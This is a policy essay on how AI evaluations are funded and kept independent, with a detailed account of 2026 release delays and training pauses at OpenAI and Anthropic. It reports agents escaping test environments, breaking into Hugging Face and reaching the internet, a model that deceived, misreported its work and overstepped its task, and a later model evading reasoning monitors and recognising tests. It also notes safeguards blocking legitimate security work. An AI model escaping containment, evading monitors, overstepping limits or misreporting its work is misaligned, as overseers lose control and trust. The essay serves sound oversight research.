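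Governments can also pay for methods that several evaluators share. A renewed Senate bill would set up testbeds for the capabilities and limitations of AI systems, using the Department of Energy's national laboratories, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. DualChem, the chemistry test, is a smaller example. The government chose the subject, and the company Scale AI helped build the test and ran it on about 30 models. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could easily do the same in any other field, but he was promoting his company's services, and the first test took 20 months.

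Whatever its budget, an evaluator can get access to an unreleased model, extra weeks before a launch or the right to publish its findings only if the developer agrees or a law requires it. Two bills in Congress would give the government some information without needing developers' consent. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department periodic assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can greatly accelerate AI research.

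### Who chooses the evaluator

When a company chooses and pays its evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh compare this with letting carmakers judge their own crash tests. The British and American institutes also test models, so the paper goes too far in saying that claims about AI safety rely entirely on tests by developers or by evaluators the developers chose. But the institutes can't test everything, and private evaluators do much of the work.

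Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit and oversee evaluators. Companies that joined would pay fees to fund the audits, and the clearinghouse would assign evaluators to companies. Garcia and Siegel Singh would prefer independent government agencies to do more of the work directly, but they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened those agencies' expertise and independence.

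A hypothetical example shows why the assignment matters. Three accredited evaluators examine models with the same hidden fault. The strictest finds it 90% of the time, the next 70% and the most lenient 40%. If a clearinghouse assigned them at random, they would find the fault in 67% of audits. A company that could choose its own evaluator and wanted a clean report would hire the most lenient, reducing the chance of discovery to 40%. Over time, the strict evaluators would also lose business and might relax their standards to survive.

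Random assignment would remove that pressure. In this respect the plan is stricter than American financial auditing, which Garcia and Siegel Singh cite as a model. Listed American companies choose and pay their own auditors, although an independent board oversees those auditors. The plan's weakness is that it is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay out unless customers or insurers insist on an audit. The delay would then fall on the developers that joined, much as it fell on Alder in the hospital example.

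Public money doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Alongside the Institute's £120 million, the British government announced a new biosecurity laboratory, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for free use of their AI models. The laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats, so the companies aren't paying for tests of their own models. But the government could lose the credits if its Institute embarrasses the companies. The credits probably cost the companies much less than £200 million to provide, which makes them a cheap way to gain goodwill.

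An evaluator is therefore safer with several kinds of income, none large enough to give the payer power over it. Long grants would help too, because a government can cut off funding to an evaluator whose findings it dislikes as easily as a company can stop hiring one.

### Preparing for a slowdown that may not be needed

The Institute for Progress wants the American government to prepare for AI systems that automate much of AI research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure that pacing such research would do more good than harm. They see some evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but don't know how much it would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They also worry that a government might regulate badly, or that angry voters might push it into a broad ban on new data centres.

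They therefore propose only steps they think would be worthwhile even if the danger never arrives. Each step should address serious and irreversible harms, cost little or bring clear benefits anyway, and barely slow the spread of existing AI. It also shouldn't put careful laboratories and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that a few companies could exploit.

One group of recommendations would improve the government's own ability to understand automated research and respond to it. The proposed version of pacing starts with specifying thresholds for how much automation is likely to create severe risks. If a company passed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading existing AI more quickly. This policy could not start without evaluators who can tell when a company has passed a threshold.

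Another group would speed up development of technology for verifying agreements. Hardly anyone will buy such technology until there is an agreement to check, which makes it a good candidate for public money. A $100 million programme with a 10% chance of being needed would pay off if having the tools ready in that case were worth more than $1 billion. Project Vela took most of a decade to deliver, so waiting until both sides want an agreement could mean a long delay.

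Part of the House committee's $15 million would fund research on checking where AI chips are, which is a small start. Such checks could show whether someone had moved chips to a forbidden country, but not what a model running on them could do.

Fist and colleagues also want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain time for managing risks. The race models give this some support, but the United States didn't use its lead in missiles that way.

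Fist and colleagues' advice on openness is harder to reconcile with slowing a race. They want companies to share more about the science of AI progress, as OpenAI did in its GPT-3 paper and Google did with its scaling laws. Research of that kind helped developers get better models for the same money. Fist and colleagues reply that the leading companies in America and China probably know most of the general findings already, and they propose keeping important breakthroughs out of public reports. That answer is reasonable for the leaders, but companies just behind them might still learn something useful, which would bring more companies close enough to race.

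### What researchers would study next

Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets out the foundation's research priorities for the year, with advice from experts in universities, companies and non-profits. One priority is a science of evaluation, and the foundation wants tests that measure what they are supposed to measure, predict how a model will behave in real use and remain informative after developers start training for a high score.

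One of its questions is how to estimate failures too rare to appear in a test. Suppose an agent deletes important files once in every 10,000 tasks. An evaluator who watches it do 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong:

$$(1-0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.905$$

If customers then give the agent a million tasks a day, it will delete files about 100 times a day. More tests help, but a company in a hurry won't wait for millions of them, so a method that predicts rare failures from a few trials would be very valuable.

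Schmidt Sciences also wants researchers to build simple systems that reliably misbehave in a known way. Evaluators could use them to check that a test detects a fault they know is there, much as Rowe and Martin checked that their polyoma DNA could still infect mice. Such systems would be fairly cheap to build, and would make it easier to believe a test that finds no fault.

Two of the foundation's other questions are directly about incentives. The first is how to design tests that stay valid when people deliberately optimise for them, and the second is when a developer or a model has reason to reveal capabilities that an evaluator doesn't know about. These questions are closer to economics than to computer science, so a funder might do well to recruit economists.

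At least one of the foundation's priorities could speed up a race. The foundation wants to know how autonomy and time horizons grow with a model's size and the computing power it uses. Evaluators would learn which dangers to expect, but developers would also learn what a larger investment would buy, as they did from the first scaling laws.

Experts advising a funder can judge whether a scientific question is important and whether anyone is likely to answer it. They may favour their own subjects, and those who work at AI companies also have commercial interests. Even disinterested experts would mostly be guessing about a race, since knowing how to detect deception in a language model gives them no special insight into whether Google would delay a product because Anthropic had delayed one.

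## Release decisions and pauses at AI companies, 2025–2026

AI companies delayed or restricted several models in 2026, so outsiders can look at what the companies had measured beforehand and what competitors did meanwhile. OpenAI made four such decisions between July and September and published a good deal about them.

| When | What came first | What OpenAI did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
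| July–August | Its agents broke into another company during a test | Paused some training of models it meant to release | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest run |
| August–September | Tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra was exceptionally good at hacking | Paused some internal work, then released the model with limits on hacking help | 27 days from first warning to release |
| September | An agent in training reached the internet | Paused training of its most capable models | 11 days |
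| September | GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in tests of honesty and of keeping to its task | Cancelled an October release | A successor came out on 17 November |

Tests prompted the two decisions about Astra models, and accidents prompted the two pauses in training. The pauses are weaker evidence for the proposal, because a company may well stop after an accident even if nobody has funded any measurement.

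### A threshold for hacking

OpenAI assesses dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in December 2023 that sets the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

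On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also planned to ask government agencies and independent groups to test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

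By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it combined previously unknown flaws into working attacks on both.

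The existing test had stopped being informative just when OpenAI needed it. The company could replace it within weeks because researchers constantly disclose new software flaws, and a computer can check whether an attack works. Nobody has a similar supply of new, checkable questions for testing a model's honesty.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model the most capable it had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers got the model's most advanced hacking features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI had trained the model to resist attempts by everyone else to trick it into giving forbidden help. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

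The finding did more to steer Astra's release than to slow it. OpenAI says it delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks, but does not say when it would otherwise have released the model.

This is fairly good evidence that a test can change a decision, because OpenAI had set the threshold before it saw the result. It took the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology. But OpenAI also wrote the definition, ran most of the tests and decided that its own safeguards were good enough. A phrase such as "many well-protected systems" leaves room for judgement, and the people who make that judgement are under pressure to sell the model.

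In April 2026, Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. About five months later, OpenAI released a model with similar abilities, though it too restricted the strongest of them. Even if rivals catch up, a delay like Anthropic's can be useful because it gives organisations time to repair flaws before similar models become common.

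OpenAI tightened its limits on cybersecurity help again with GPT-6.2 Astra in November because of what its tests found. In a test using the recent browser flaws, the model ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). No model solved the 15 hardest challenges in a separate test by an outside firm. OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter limits made GPT-6.2 less useful than its predecessor even for permitted security work.

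### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case so far of propensity tests stopping a release. The company had planned to release the model in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in tests, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user.

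Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making the new model more persistent and making sure that it stayed within its authority, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The model was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, which customers would have liked. A test of capability alone would probably have counted this persistence as an improvement.

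OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's expected stock market listing (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Because OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an improved Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out.

The effect of the wait on safety is less clear. In its own safety report, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model acts as people intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A similar problem was one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. Without comparable figures for GPT-6.1, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed most of the problem or accepted more of it the second time.

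GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores indicate worse behaviour, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. He may be right, but unchanged behaviour would also produce similar scores.

Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much such results can depend on the test. OpenAI built simulations that tempted models to break into the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The British AI Security Institute simulated a different unauthorised attack and found Astra more likely to carry it out than Sol. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's anti-hacking filters switched off.

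The new model, Astra, was much safer than the old one on OpenAI's test but nearly five times worse on the Institute's. OpenAI had based its test on a recent accident and had specially trained Astra to respect security restrictions. The training may have taught Astra to behave safely in situations like the one OpenAI tested without making it more careful in others. The Institute's results became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after customers began using the model.

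### Pauses after accidents

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had expected the environment to contain them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week later (Fortune, 2026).

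OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It now uses software to monitor what models do during training and tests, which adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

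On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline during training contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. This response was much faster than in July. But in August, OpenAI had said that its teams should pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss the most serious kind of alert within 30 minutes. Either this alert had a lower priority or the teams took longer than the company intended.

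After an accident, OpenAI paused training, testing and all tool use for its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, its engineers had teams of agents try to escape from the research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and ways to reach the internet. In response, OpenAI repaired the flaws and decided to train its leading models without internet access.

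OpenAI paused at least part of its most advanced training for at least 25 of the 73 days between discovering the break-in on 20 July and resuming on 1 October. It still released GPT-6 Astra during that period, and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. The pauses were costly but didn't lead to a long gap between products.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. The company said in a post on 31 August that it had halted hacking evaluations by outside groups and had paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

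Testing is itself risky because evaluators often remove a model's safeguards to find out the most it can do, and those safeguards would protect everyone else if the model escaped. An accident can also reduce what outsiders can measure, as it did at Anthropic. Anyone who pays for more tests of dangerous capabilities should probably also pay for secure places to run them.

These accidents also raise doubts about measuring models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened much earlier in development. To prevent this kind of harm, a funder needs evaluators who can examine a model during training.

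### Competitors and broken pledges

Competitors kept releasing models during OpenAI's pauses. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, while OpenAI's largest training run was on hold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first, the day before that pause ended. 9to5Mac, Reuters and 9to5Google reported these launches.

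The other companies had probably finished most of the work on these models before OpenAI paused, so the launches aren't evidence that anyone sped up to take advantage. But no company visibly waited either. If customers could switch to a competitor during the pause, OpenAI delayed its own models more than it delayed AI in general.

Anthropic had already changed its policy with this problem in mind. In February 2026, it dropped the unconditional pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to how a self-interested company behaves in the race models, where a leader can be careful only if it is far enough ahead.

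The change also makes information about rivals more important. Under the new policy, whether Anthropic pauses to fix a serious fault could depend on how big a lead it thinks it has over OpenAI, so testing how dangerous the model is would not be enough to decide whether to pause.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 is plausible, but a company may cite safety when its reason is commercial. GPT-6.2 was more efficient than GPT-6 Astra and cheaper for developers, so OpenAI may have had other reasons to skip a version. No outsider has published the test results for GPT-6.1 or the discussions that followed them.

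The causes also overlap. OpenAI attributed its August slowdown to both the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. It might have treated the Astra result less seriously without the break-in, or restarted its largest run sooner without the Astra result, so nobody can say how many days of delay each one caused.

Unannounced restraint, by contrast, makes tests seem less influential than they are. Suppose tests reveal faults in ten versions of a model, and the company quietly retrains eight and publicly cancels two. Outsiders would see only two of the ten decisions that the tests changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Such reviews could stop many models that the public never hears about, or almost none.

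According to the same document, OpenAI's new requirements slow its releases. The company has an interest in being seen as careful, particularly while governments consider regulation, but someone with access to its records could at least check the 20% spent on monitoring.

### The calls for pacing

In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked in an open letter for tools to pace AI development. They wanted the option to slow down, rather than an immediate slowdown. Measurement is one such tool, since companies would struggle to keep to an agreed pace that nobody could check.

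In his 12 September essay on pacing the frontier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work within AI companies, that the companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate with each other. Anthropic committed to allowing in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

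Embedded evaluators could make hidden progress visible, and Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that pacing often can't last without that visibility. But letting evaluators in doesn't by itself slow a company down. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR thought Anthropic's pace, which had nearly doubled in a year, could by default accelerate further.

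This may not be hypocrisy, because most of the period METR measured came before Amodei's essay, and a company that wants everyone to slow down together may still race while its rivals do. A company that never intended to slow down would behave the same way. Only its behaviour after rivals agree to a limit could distinguish the two, and no such agreement exists.

### The case against pacing

One objection is that pacing protects the companies already ahead. If the leaders agree to a common speed, a newcomer that has to follow the same rule can't overtake them. Safeguards have a similar effect, because spending an extra 20% on monitoring is harder for a small firm than for OpenAI. Amodei also made his call while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. His proposal could be correct even if it benefits his company, but that possible benefit is a good reason not to let the leading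 companies set the rules for everyone.

Competition between the US and China is a more serious difficulty. An agreement among American companies does not bind Chinese ones, and if the American lead were only a month, a delay as long as the one over GPT-6.1 could use up most of it. Companies that expect this will resist any pause whose end they can't predict.

Delay also harms people who would have used the models well. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, including that of people who protect computer systems. A defender who has to wait for approval may leave a flaw unrepaired while an attacker uses another model to find it. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), President Trump has been unwilling to impede an industry that supports the economy and the stock market, and has praised its "tremendous self-policing".

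All of these objections are stronger against slowing development than against measuring it. An evaluator inside a company does not have to delay anything, and better targeted tests could make restrictions narrower. If Astra's evaluators could tell exactly which kinds of request were dangerous, OpenAI could stop blocking some of the others.

### The White House accord and government tests

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR reported that the accord was voluntary and signalled that the government did not plan regulation for the time being. It does not require companies to delay a model after a bad result.

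Evaluators still have little time to test models before release. A head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Government testing before release can last up to 30 days, or about 21 working days. That is just enough to meet a voluntary standard under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. But 30 days is the maximum, so a government office may get much less time, and it may need some of that time to set up its tests.

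Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks evaluators accept poor conditions because the companies have all the bargaining power. He wants a law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. No such law existed when NPR published its report. The European Union's AI Act only recommends that large developers use outside evaluators.

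### Evaluators inside the companies

In October, Anthropic began to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has some reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, because a separate business of its own helps promote Anthropic's products to companies. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it receives free use of their models and depends on them for access to unreleased ones.

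Access alone proves little, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out in its title. An evaluator also needs enough people to use the access. METR's team at Anthropic has six members, which Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs considers far too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he contrasts them with the larger, rotating teams of examiners who work inside big banks. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents and to miss some problems as a result. Krell's industry sells related services, but his point about the team's size is hard to dispute.

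Even a well-staffed team may find evidence that it can't interpret or publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from publication had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. METR could at least tell readers when a conclusion depended on unpublished evidence.

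Secrecy seems to have mattered less in an earlier pilot, in which METR examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. A company loses little commercially if a rival learns how it monitors its agents, but it could lose its lead if the rival learns why its research is speeding up. Evaluators may therefore find it easier to publish on hazards than on the pace of the race.

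OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the partners credible but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including versions of the model saved during training.

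Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

The rule about employees matters because employees often know where evaluators should look. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account. Whatever the reason, evaluators will learn less from employees who think that talking to them could end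 their careers.
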